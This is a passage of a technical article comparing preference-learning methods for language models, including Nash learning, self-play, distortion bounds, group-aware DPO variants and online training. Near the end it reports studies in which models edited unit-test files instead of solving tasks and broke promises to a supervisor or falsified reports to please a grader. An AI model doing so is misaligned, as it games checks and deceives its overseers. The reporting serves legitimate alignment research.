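Of three responses, A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B wins more comparisons in total because almost everyone prefers it to C. The Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by total wins, so B gets the highest score. With A's score set at 0, the best fit gives B 0.44 and C −0.89. These scores imply that 61% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If the reference policy produces all three responses equally often, the optimal policy for RLHF and DPO at β = 0.1 produces B 99% of the time.

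Dropping the Bradley-Terry model doesn't by itself change which response wins. IPO doesn't use the model, but it maximises the chance of beating a fixed comparison policy. If that policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time, B beats it in 63% of contests and A in 53%, so B still wins.

The argument for A is that a majority would vote for it over any alternative. That majority doesn't depend on which other responses the developer happened to collect, but the fitted scores do. If C made up less than a ninth of the training responses, A would get a higher fitted score than B, even though nobody's opinion of either had changed.

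The argument for B is that everyone ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. If a first choice is worth 1 to each person, a second choice 0.5 and a last choice 0, B's average value is 0.70 and A's is 0.55. But rankings don't show how much each person values an option. If B is worth only 0.1 to the people who rank A first, B's average falls to 0.48, below A's.

### A policy that no other policy beats

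Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that picks A. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a network that takes two responses and estimates the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Averaging this over the responses that two policies write gives the chance that one policy beats the other. The goal is

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of: P(π beats π′)

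This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the contest. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by switching to another policy. Since both players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists. In the voting example, the equilibrium policy always writes A.

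Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty for both players, so the first player's payoff becomes

P(π beats π′) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives the reason, which is that the KL terms make the payoff strictly concave in one player's policy and strictly convex in the other's. The equilibrium has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with a win rate in place of the reward:

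π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(P(y beats π)/β)

Suppose the reference policy in the voting example produces each response equally often. At β = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces A 54% of the time, B 41% and C 5%. At β = 0.01, it produces A 99% of the time. Win rates lie between 0 and 1 and often differ by only a few points, so a given β keeps the policy much closer to the reference when training uses win rates than when it uses fitted scores.

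Preference models also depend less on the choice of training responses. A fitted score measures how well a response does against the other responses in the dataset, so adding or removing copies of C can reverse the order of A and B. A preference model estimates the share of people who prefer A to B, which doesn't depend on how often C appears. Munos and colleagues point out that this independence is exact only with unlimited data and a perfect model. In practice, the estimate is worse for kinds of response that are rare in the data.

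They also suggest that optimising for preferences instead of a scalar reward could avoid reward hacking. That seems optimistic, since a preference model is also a trained network, and a policy can learn to exploit its errors. If the preference model overrates long answers, the equilibrium policy will write long answers.

### Cycles and mixtures

Sometimes a population's preferences are circular, so every response loses to another. Munos and colleagues give an example with three equal groups. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs and picks at random. B then beats A, A beats C, and C beats B, each in two-thirds of choices. A population can have circular preferences like this even if none of its members does. Psychologists have long debated whether individuals have them.

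No set of scores can describe a cycle. Nash learning instead trains a policy that gives each response a third of the time, and no policy beats that mixture. If the first group shrinks to 30% and the other two grow to 35% each, the equilibrium changes only slightly, to 35% A, 35% B and 30% C. But A now has a slightly higher fitted score than the others, so RLHF without a KL penalty produces a policy that gives only A. If the first group had grown slightly instead, the RLHF policy would have given only B.

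Munos and colleagues consider the mixture better aligned with the diversity of people's preferences. It is more stable, but it doesn't match responses to people, so a member of any group still gets a response at random.

Cycles are also the main reason Nash learning mixes responses. With only two responses and 51% of people preferring A, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always produces A, and the other 49% never get the response they want. Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy beats, but such a policy can still ignore a minority's preferences.

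### Self-play

Finding the equilibrium seems to require training two policies against each other, which takes more memory and is often unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that one policy is enough. The game is symmetric, so two players who start with the same policy and follow the same learning rule will always have the same policy. Training can therefore repeat three steps with a single policy:

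1. The policy writes several responses to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares them, and each response's reward is its win rate against the others.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO makes responses with high rewards more probable.

In an idealised version, each round updates the policy by the rule

new π(y) is proportional to π(y) · e^(α · P(y beats π))

where α is the step size. This is what happens in the voting example with α = 5:

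| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 33% | 55% | 12% |
| 2 | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 47% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

B gains at first because it beats C so easily. As the policy produces C less often, B gets fewer of those easy wins, and A's win rate overtakes B's once C makes up less than a ninth of the responses. A reward fitted to the first round's responses and then frozen would have kept pushing the policy towards B. Swamy and colleagues note that ordinary RLHF or DPO might also reach the equilibrium on average if the developer kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and updated the reward often enough.

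The paper describes reward-based methods as finding a "Copeland winner", which can be confusing. The term usually means the response that beats the most rivals, which would be A, but the paper's formula adds up margins of victory, so it picks B when votes are divided.

Self-play has a drawback when preferences form a cycle, because the policy can keep circling the equilibrium without settling. The guarantee that Swamy and colleagues prove covers the average of the policies from all rounds, and storing that many copies of a large language model is impractical. Munos and colleagues avoid the problem with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy then approaches the equilibrium of the game with KL penalties. After T rounds, the KL divergence between the two is at most

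8 / (β² (T + 1))

At β = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T + 1), so it is of little use until training has run for thousands of rounds. The proof also assumes that the algorithm can adjust every response's probability separately. For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximation in which the policy generates one response and the blend generates another. The policy's reward is its response's chance of winning minus 0.5, with a KL penalty. Subtracting 0.5, the win rate of a response against itself, provides a baseline without a value network.

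Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace the reinforcement learning with a squared loss. Their method, SPPO, starts from the same idealised update. Taking logarithms shows that the log of each response's probability should change by α times its win rate, minus a normaliser that is the same for every response. Since the average win rate is one half, Wu and colleagues approximate the normaliser by α/2. With π_old as the policy from the previous round, the loss is

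loss = ( log[π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] − α · [P(y beats π_old) − 0.5] )²

At α = 5, a response that wins 70% of its contests should become e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as probable, and one that wins 30% should become 0.37 times as probable. SPPO gives each response its own target, so it avoids DPO's problem of making both responses in a pair less probable.

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* classifies SPPO as Nash learning in which the current policy serves as its own reference. This limits how far the policy moves in each round, but nothing keeps it close to the original model. SPPO used PairRM, an existing preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, to compare responses. Training leads towards a policy that no other policy beats in PairRM's comparisons, so the result is only as good as PairRM's predictions of what people prefer.

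### Distortion: how much average utility a method can lose

The voting example doesn't settle which rule is better, because the answer depends on how much people care. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare methods by their worst case. They define a method's distortion as the largest possible value of

(best achievable average utility) / (average utility under the method's policy)

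over all populations. A distortion of 3 means that for some population, people on average get only a third of the utility they could have had. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry model, with s setting how sharply choices follow utilities. The analysis looks at one prompt at a time, with unlimited comparisons and a policy that can be any distribution. If there is a KL limit, the best achievable policy has to respect it too, and the worst case also covers every possible reference policy and limit.

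Gölz and colleagues give the example of people who would pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which corresponds to s = 4.6.

| Method | Without a KL limit | Without a KL limit, at s = 4.6 | With a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | about s/2 | 2.3 | about s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | at least about s for large s, at most about s²/4 | between 3.1 and 5.5 | exponential in s, or unbounded |

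The exact distortion for Nash learning is (s/2) · (1 + e^−s)/(1 − e^−s), which is close to s/2 unless s is small. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two produce the same policy in this analysis.

No method can do better than about s/2 when each person makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose s = 5 and there are a hundred possible responses, one of which is special. About 20% of people value the special response at 1 and every other response at 0. The other 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for any other.

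When the special response is compared with another one, the smaller group picks it 99% of the time and the larger group 38% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. The other responses also tie with one another, so every comparison in the dataset is an even split and no analysis can identify the special response. A method that guesses will almost always pick a response worth 0.08, when the special response is worth 0.20, or 2.5 times as much.

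The information disappears because the logistic curve flattens. A utility difference of 0.1 moves a person's choice 12 percentage points away from 50%. A difference of 1.0, ten times as large, moves it only 49 points, about four times as far. Strong preferences therefore count for less than half of what they should, relative to weak ones.

With two or more comparisons per person, a method could look for people who repeatedly pick the special response. Nash learning and RLHF don't, because they ignore who made each comparison. Gölz and colleagues show that the s/2 limit still applies to any method that seldom picks a response that loses to every other, which includes Nash learning and RLHF.

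Nash learning reaches the limit because its policy gets at least half the votes against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Each unit of a policy's average utility can add at most s/4 to its share of the vote, while each unit of its rival's takes away at least σ(s) − 0.5, or nearly a half. A policy that at least ties must therefore have at least about 2/s of its rival's average utility. For RLHF, the corresponding argument has to use the average response in the dataset as an intermediate step, which brings in the same factor twice and leads to s²/4.

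### What the bounds mean in two examples

A method with low distortion can still miss the best response. In the earlier two-response example with s = 5, 60% of people preferred A by 0.4 and 40% preferred B by 1.0. A won 53% of comparisons, although B was better on average. Nash learning also picks A, because A wins the only contest. If each group gets nothing from the response it likes less, A's average utility is 0.24 and B's is 0.40. The ratio is 1.7, within the distortion limit of about 2.5. When there are only two responses and no KL limit, Nash learning and a fitted score always pick the same response.

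They can differ greatly when there are more responses and the policy has to stay close to the reference. The following example adapts one from Gölz and colleagues, again with s = 5.

| Response | Value to 97% of people | Value to 3% of people | Average utility | Wins against C | Share of training responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% | 0.5% |
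| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – | 99% |

In a direct comparison, 71% of people would pick A over B. But nearly all the comparisons that involve A or B are against C, and B does slightly better than A in those because a small group loves it. The fitted score therefore ranks B above A. This would be harmless if the policy could write C, which has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose the reference policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C. With a KL limit of 0.69 nats, the policy can put nearly all its probability on A or on B, but very little on C. RLHF and DPO choose B, which gives people on average less than a sixth of the utility that A would. Nash learning compares A and B directly and chooses A.

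In examples of this kind, the loss grows exponentially with s. If the developer can choose the two responses in a pair jointly, for example by always matching certain responses with each other, the loss has no upper limit. Nash learning keeps its bound of about s/2 in both cases.

In the examples behind the exponential bound, the training responses differ greatly from what the reference policy generates. Developers often reuse other models' data, so the mismatch is realistic, but a dataset as lopsided as the one in the table would be unusual. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad RLHF can be when the reference policy generates the training responses, as in DPO's original recipe. The bounds also describe worst cases. For a particular population, RLHF can do better than Nash learning, as it does in the voting example if a second choice is worth half as much as a first.

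A policy with the highest possible average utility could still leave some people with none. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this, calling high average utility necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness to future work.

### Policies for hidden groups

Nash learning still produces one policy for everyone. If one group wants thorough answers and another wants short ones, a developer could serve both better by training a policy for each. But datasets rarely record which group a labeller belongs to.

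EM-DPO, which Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis proposed in 2024, infers the groups from the labels. "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure for data with hidden categories. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe methods of this kind as inferring hidden preference types and training a policy for each. The developer chooses the number of types, gives each type its own policy, and alternates between two steps:

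1. Estimate the probability that each labeller belongs to each type, from how well each type's policy predicts that labeller's choices.
2. Train each type's policy with the DPO loss, weighting each labeller's pairs by the probability that the labeller belongs to that type.

Suppose labellers come in two equally common types, and one labeller makes three choices. The first type's policy gave each choice an 80% chance, and the second type's policy gave each 40%. The three choices together are eight times as likely under the first type, so the probability that the labeller belongs to it is 89%. After only one choice, it would have been 67%. The method therefore needs several comparisons from each person to separate the types well.

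*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a related method that infers a type for each preference pair instead of for each labeller. It proves that, if the objective is smooth and bounded enough, the two alternating steps converge to a point where small changes bring no further improvement. That point could still be a poor division of the data, and a good division might follow the topic of the prompt more than the tastes of the labellers.

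A developer with a policy for each type must decide which one a new user should get. The developer can ask the user or watch a few of the user's choices. EM-DPO can also combine its policies into one by minimising the largest regret of any type, where regret is how much worse a type does under the shared policy than under its own.

### Preferences that differ in strength

People can agree on which response is better but differ in how much they care. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, build this into the DPO loss without identifying any groups. DPO multiplies the log-ratio gap between two responses by a fixed β. MixDPO multiplies it by a random strength, b, and averages the predicted preference over the possible values of b:

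loss = −log( average over b of σ(b · gap) )

Imai and colleagues learned the distribution of b together with the policy. They tried lognormal and gamma distributions, both starting with an average strength of about 0.1, DPO's usual β. They estimated the average for the lognormal with 16 random draws at each update and used an exact formula for the gamma. If everyone's preferences have the same strength, the learned distribution can shrink to a single value, which gives ordinary DPO.

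Suppose b is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability. At a gap of 50, DPO with β = 0.1 predicts that 99% of labellers choose the favoured response, while MixDPO predicts 87%, because it allows for people who hardly care. If a label contradicts the policy at a gap of −50, MixDPO corrects the policy only about a seventh as strongly as DPO does, because it treats the label as a weakly held preference.

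That is sensible if the labeller was nearly indifferent, but it can be a mistake if the labeller belongs to a minority with strong views. Both distributions allow only positive values of b, so everyone in the model prefers the same response, though with different strengths. MixDPO can represent people who care less about thoroughness, but not people who want brevity.

### Protecting the worst-off group

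When the groups are known, or a method like EM-DPO has estimated them, the developer still has to decide how to weigh them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, fits a separate reward model for each group and trains one policy for the group that does worst:

maximise over π the minimum over groups g of: average of r_g(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the two-response example, the larger group gets 0.4 from A and the smaller group gets 1.0 from B. Without a KL penalty, the best policy under this objective writes A 71% of the time and B 29%, which gives each group an average of 0.29. Always writing B would raise the overall average to 0.40 but give the larger group nothing.

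Group size doesn't affect the result, so the policy would be the same if the second group were 1% of the population instead of 40%. People who think every group deserves a minimum level of service will see this as the purpose of the method, but people who count individuals equally will see it as a flaw.

Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing rewards between groups. Preference labels alone don't allow this because they determine only differences in reward within each group. The developer has to pick a common zero point, such as each group's average reward under the reference policy. Even then, a group that chooses more consistently will appear to have larger differences in reward.

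Group-robust DPO applies the same idea without reward models. Each pair carries a group label, and training minimises the DPO loss of the group with the highest loss. In practice, training gives more weight to groups with high losses and updates the weights as it goes. This helps when a small group has a high loss because its pairs have had little influence on the policy. But if a group's members choose at random, no policy can bring its average loss below 0.69. A worst-group objective could then put much of the weight on labelling error.

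### Weighted criteria

If the conflict is between criteria, the developer can fit each one separately and choose how much each should count. MODPO, a version of DPO for several objectives, does this with one set of preference pairs for each criterion. Suppose the developer gives helpfulness a weight of w and harmlessness a weight of 1 − w. The policy's implicit reward should then equal

w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness

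up to a constant for each prompt. MODPO first fits a reward model for harmlessness. Solving the equation for helpfulness gives a score that it can fit to the helpfulness pairs:

loss = −log σ( [implicit reward gap − (1 − w) · harmlessness gap] / w )

Both gaps are the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Suppose w = 0.5 and the more helpful response in a pair scores 2 points lower on harmlessness. When training starts, the implicit reward gap is 0, so the expression inside σ is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If the two responses were equally harmless, the loss would be 0.69 and the factor that scales the gradient would be about four times as large. MODPO therefore learns much less from pairs in which the more helpful response is also more harmful.

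The developer can train several policies with different weights on the criteria, then choose among them or let users choose. This makes the trade-off explicit. But the method brings back a reward model for every criterion but one, and those models can have exploitable errors. It also leaves open who should set the weights.

### Disagreement makes coverage harder

Methods that drop the single score need data with broader coverage. With Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO's guarantee requires good coverage only of the policy the developer hopes to match. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have such a guarantee for general preferences, where the goal is a policy that no other policy beats.

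A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the dataset contains only responses A and B, each half the time, and they tie. A third response, C, never appears. Two populations fit these data equally well:

| | C against A | C against B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | loses 30–70 | always wins | Always write A |
| Population 2 | always wins | loses 30–70 | Always write B |

In each population, the best policy's response makes up half the data, so that policy is well covered. But the developer can't tell from the data which population it came from, even with unlimited comparisons. If the developer chooses A and the population is the second one, C beats the policy every time. The best hedge is to write A and B 29% of the time each and C 43%, but some rival policy still beats it by about 59 to 41.

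This could not happen with a single score, because A and B tie and so would have equal scores, and C would do equally well against both. Scores let a method infer the result of one contest from the results of others. When people's preferences don't fit a score, the developer needs evidence about each contest that matters.

Huang and colleagues prove a more general theorem. They construct two populations in which the best policy never makes any response more than twice as probable as the reference policy does. For any method and any number of comparisons, in at least one of the two populations some rival policy beats the method's policy by at least 53 to 47, on average over possible datasets.

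They also give a weaker guarantee for a self-play version of χPO, which fits a preference model to the fixed dataset and then trains the policy against itself with the χ² penalty. The guarantee holds if, for every policy, the data cover some rival that does nearly as well against it as the strongest rival would. This requires less coverage than covering all policies, but more than covering one good policy. In the example above, the condition fails because the strongest rival is C.

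Over-optimisation and preference conflict are therefore connected. A developer who drops the single score to represent disagreement needs reliable comparisons with more of the responses that could beat the policy, and a fixed dataset often lacks those comparisons.

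## The case for keeping a reward signal and sampling new responses

On this fourth view, policies over-optimise because training relies on scores for responses that the data never covered. The remedy is to collect the missing comparisons: keep sampling responses from the policy as it changes, and have a person, a language model or a reward model judge each new batch. Standard DPO does neither. Researchers who hold this view broadly agree that online training tends to beat offline training, but they disagree about why.

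### The KL penalty on fresh responses

One explanation is that RLHF limits the policy's drift with a KL penalty computed on the policy's own new responses, while DPO restrains the policy only on the responses in its preference pairs. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this difference matters.

An example adapted from their proof shows how DPO can shift probability to a response missing from its data. The reference policy writes responses A and B about half the time each and C once in a billion times, and β is 0.1. Suppose DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low. This error multiplies the probability of each by e^(−0.01/0.1), or about 0.905. The remaining 9.5% goes to C, which doesn't appear in the data. The DPO loss stays the same because it depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B.

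In RLHF, a reward model could also be badly wrong about C. But if all its scores lie within a range of 1, the optimal policy can make C at most e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000, times as probable as the reference does. C would still appear only about twice in 100,000 responses. More generally, if R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores, the RLHF optimum satisfies

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ R/β

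The reference policy has no KL penalty, so a policy that beats it on the RLHF objective must get at least β · KL more reward. If rewards lie within a range of width R, the extra reward can't exceed R, so the KL divergence is at most R/β. Developers often clip or normalise reward scores, so a limited range is a realistic assumption. DPO's implicit reward has no such limit.

RLHF therefore needs good coverage only of policies within a KL divergence of R/β from the reference, while DPO and IPO need global coverage. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods also need global coverage, though χPO seems to be an exception because it has a single-policy guarantee. RLHF's weaker requirement can still be hard to meet, since coverage can be very poor even at a modest KL divergence.

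The argument so far implies that training needs new responses but not new judgements of them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled responses. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44% to 51% and cut the KL divergence from 69 nats to 49. The benefit was smaller in general chat, at about two points on AlpacaEval 2. HyPO's summaries still fell short of those PPO produced in earlier work, so controlling drift probably explains only part of online training's advantage.

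### When judging is easier than writing

Three of the researchers behind the coverage proof later helped write *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which looks for another explanation. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from the same fixed pairs that DPO would use, so its scores for fresh responses contain no new information about what people want. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO end with the same policy, whatever the data cover, if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect.

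In their experiments on summarisation, online training still outperformed offline training. Both versions used the DPO loss, the same settings and the same human labels, and both regularised the policy in the same way, so regularisation can't fully explain the result. The online version's advantage didn't come simply from having more examples, since nearly tripling its prompts barely improved the win rate.

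The team's preferred explanation is that a reward model that judges responses well can be simpler than a policy that writes good ones. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. If networks learn simple rules from fewer examples, a reward model can become accurate on a dataset too small to teach a policy directly. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with that reward model, using computation instead of more labels.

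This explanation predicts that a small reward model should be good enough for a large policy. In the team's tests, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one of the same size. It also predicts that online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and the team tested this in two ways:

- They asked for two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. Online training added only about one percentage point to the win rate.
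- They scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words match a human-written reference summary in order. A judge would have to know the reference summary for each post, and anyone who knew it could simply write it out. Online training added nothing.

The ROUGE-L test is more convincing because an extra pass of offline training slightly improved the score, so the policy still had room to improve. Two-word summaries may leave too little room for one method to beat another. Neither test measures how complex the learned reward is inside the network, and all of this evidence comes from summarisation.

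### How separate and implicit rewards generalise

How a model treats unfamiliar responses depends on how it generalises from familiar ones, so DPO's tendency to shift probability to unlabelled responses can even be useful. Suppose a policy starts by writing A, B and C equally often, and its features place B halfway between A and C. Labellers prefer B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the policy learns to move in the direction from A to B, it might end up writing A 9% of the time, B 24% and C 67%. B has become less probable even though labellers preferred it, but the policy has improved if C is the best of the three. Song and colleagues use a similar example to explain how DPO can find good responses that its dataset lacks.

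Several studies had found that DPO's implicit reward ranks new responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training both kinds of reward from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, changing only how the score was computed. The table gives the share of new pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

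| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths with different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

A separate reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends to reflect meaning, whereas DPO's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes "I agree" more probable doesn't necessarily make "That's my view too" more probable, and can make it less so, because the two openings compete for probability at the same point in the text. In a controlled test, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model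 to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both were 100% accurate on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the separate reward model was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time.

This result is good evidence for keeping a separate reward model when the policy is likely to express familiar ideas in new words. It doesn't extend to every kind of unfamiliar response, because after training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten points better than the separate reward model on maths and code.

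Razin and colleagues also reject one use of the maze argument. Swamy's team had suggested that implicit rewards are less accurate because a model must learn to write in order to judge. Razin's team trained a model to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find. The implicit reward judged 99.3% of new pairs correctly, slightly more than the separate reward model, yet the same model produced no correct routes. The difficulty of writing therefore doesn't explain why implicit and separate rewards differ in accuracy, though it may still explain why RLHF trains better policies than DPO.

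### Online DPO

Developers can train on fresh responses without going back to PPO. Online DPO applies the DPO loss to pairs of responses that the current policy has just written and a judge has labelled. In the version that *SAIL* (2026) traces to Guo and colleagues, the policy writes two responses and another language model picks one. Swamy and colleagues had the policy write 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and used the top response as the chosen one and the bottom response as the rejected one. Their reference policy was whichever policy had written the responses.

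Online DPO keeps DPO's simple loss and needs no value network, but it again requires generating and judging responses during training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that online DPO can converge to the true model, though only in a simplified linear setting where responses are not sequences of tokens.

How well online DPO resists over-optimisation depends on who or what judges the new responses. If people label each new batch, their labels can correct mistaken scores for unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues assumed this when they calculated the benefit of retraining. A frozen reward model makes the same mistakes in every round, and the policy can learn to exploit them just as it can under PPO. Some developers use the policy's own implicit reward instead of an outside judge. Swamy and colleagues found that selecting responses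 this way gave some improvement, but a separate reward model ranked them much better.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

By mid-2026, DPO was one stage in some well-known post-training recipes and absent from many others. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) compares what developers have reported.

| Model | Date | Training after the model learns to predict text |
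|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | July 2024 | Six rounds of selecting responses with a reward model, fine-tuning on them, then DPO |
| Tülu 3 | November 2024 | Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | Alternating fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 | December 2025 | Fine-tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
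| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialist models, distilled into one |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Fine-tuning, then two rounds of distillation from more than ten specialists |

A program computes a checkable reward, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running tests on code. The distinction between RLHF and DPO had blurred by 2024. Llama 3's recipe, for example, used a reward model to filter newly sampled responses and DPO to update the policy. Lambert calls DPO one of several interchangeable optimisers in this kind of multi-round training.

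The newest pattern is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which first appeared in MiMo Flash V2 in January 2026. The developer trains a specialist for each area, such as maths or coding, usually with reinforcement learning. A general model then writes its own responses, and training moves its probability for each token towards the relevant specialist's. This fits half of the fourth view, because the general model learns from new responses, but the feedback is the specialist's token probabilities instead of a reward for the whole response.

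OLMo 3's DPO stage is harder to fit with the view, because it got good results from other models' responses. In *Research in the Wild*, Geng and Lambert (2026) explain that its data is based on delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair matters most, even if both are poor. Their student model initially scored 76.0% on a test of school mathematics. Fine-tuning it on responses from a model that scored 75.7% lowered its score to 70.3%, and using responses from a model that scored 44.4% lowered it to 46.4%. DPO on pairs that contrasted the two weak models' responses instead raised it to 81.5%. OLMo 3's developers made sure that weak models contributed responses and used the worst response as the rejected one. SmolLM3's developers settled on a similar approach.

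### The reasons developers give

Neither reward hacking nor disagreement between people is prominent among the reasons for these changes. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the rise of distillation. First, reinforcement learning has become expensive, and training on maths, coding and agentic tasks together eventually makes gains in one reduce performance in another, which is a conflict between skills rather than between people. Second, separate teams can build specialists in parallel. Third, researchers have become better at distilling models on their own responses. For DPO, Lambert emphasises simplicity and lower computing costs.

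The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) cites the quality of the reward in explaining why its developers chose checkable rewards over RLHF. According to the report, every prompt had an unambiguous programmatic check, so they did not need a separate reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This concern is about errors in the reward, not specifically about a policy exploiting them. Programmatic checks also cannot settle most of the disputes in preference data, such as whether a reader should prefer the longer answer.

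Models can also exploit programs that grade their responses. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks graded by unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks.

### Policies that learn to please the grader

Reinforcement learning may also teach a policy to work out what earns reward and aim for that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a policy looks the same as a well-behaved one. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell them apart by changing what models believed about their grader and checking whether their behaviour changed to match.

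Researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. This contrast matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that everyone else wanted the same thing.

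Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The team tested an early and a late version of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, from the same training run. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| What the documents say the grader rewards | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
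| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Before the extra training, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, which tempted the models to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. In coding tasks, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless choices such as quotation marks. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leaders, the gap changed comparatively little during training.

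Højmark and colleagues' work raises a serious objection to relying on more judgements. They argue that wider training may not remove reward-seeking, because a policy that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores as well as one that pursues the developer's goals. New labels can correct a bad grader without changing the policy's tendency to do whatever the grader rewards.

The study doesn't show that DPO would avoid the problem, because it did not test DPO. A policy that trains only on fixed pairs never receives a score for its own responses, so it may be less likely to learn about graders, but that is speculation. The evidence also comes from one training run, which was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. It is stronger evidence about reinforcement learning with automated graders than about RLHF on human preferences.

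### Whose judgement the new labels reflect

Online training needs so many preference labels that developers often get them from a language model. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) shows that using these labels in place of human ones biases the DPO objective. It proposes estimating the bias from human-labelled pairs and subtracting it from the loss, with an adjustment if those pairs came from a different model.

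Even a perfectly corrected judge would match only the pooled human labels. If 60% of people want thorough answers and 40% want short ones, collecting more new comparisons would measure that split more precisely but wouldn't determine how the policy should handle it. Song and colleagues set the issue aside by assuming that all preferences come from one underlying reward. Swamy and colleagues make the same assumption for most of their analysis but acknowledge that it is unreasonable when labels come from many people. They suggest research into judges that compare two responses directly, like the preference models in Nash learning, though both groups would still share one policy.

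## Does over-optimisation stop when the reward model is removed?

Over-optimisation continues even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. Policies trained with DPO and its relatives also improve at first and then get worse as they move away from the reference policy. The problem could still be milder than in RLHF, as DPO's supporters claim, and some changes to the loss reduce the decline.

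### The same rise and fall

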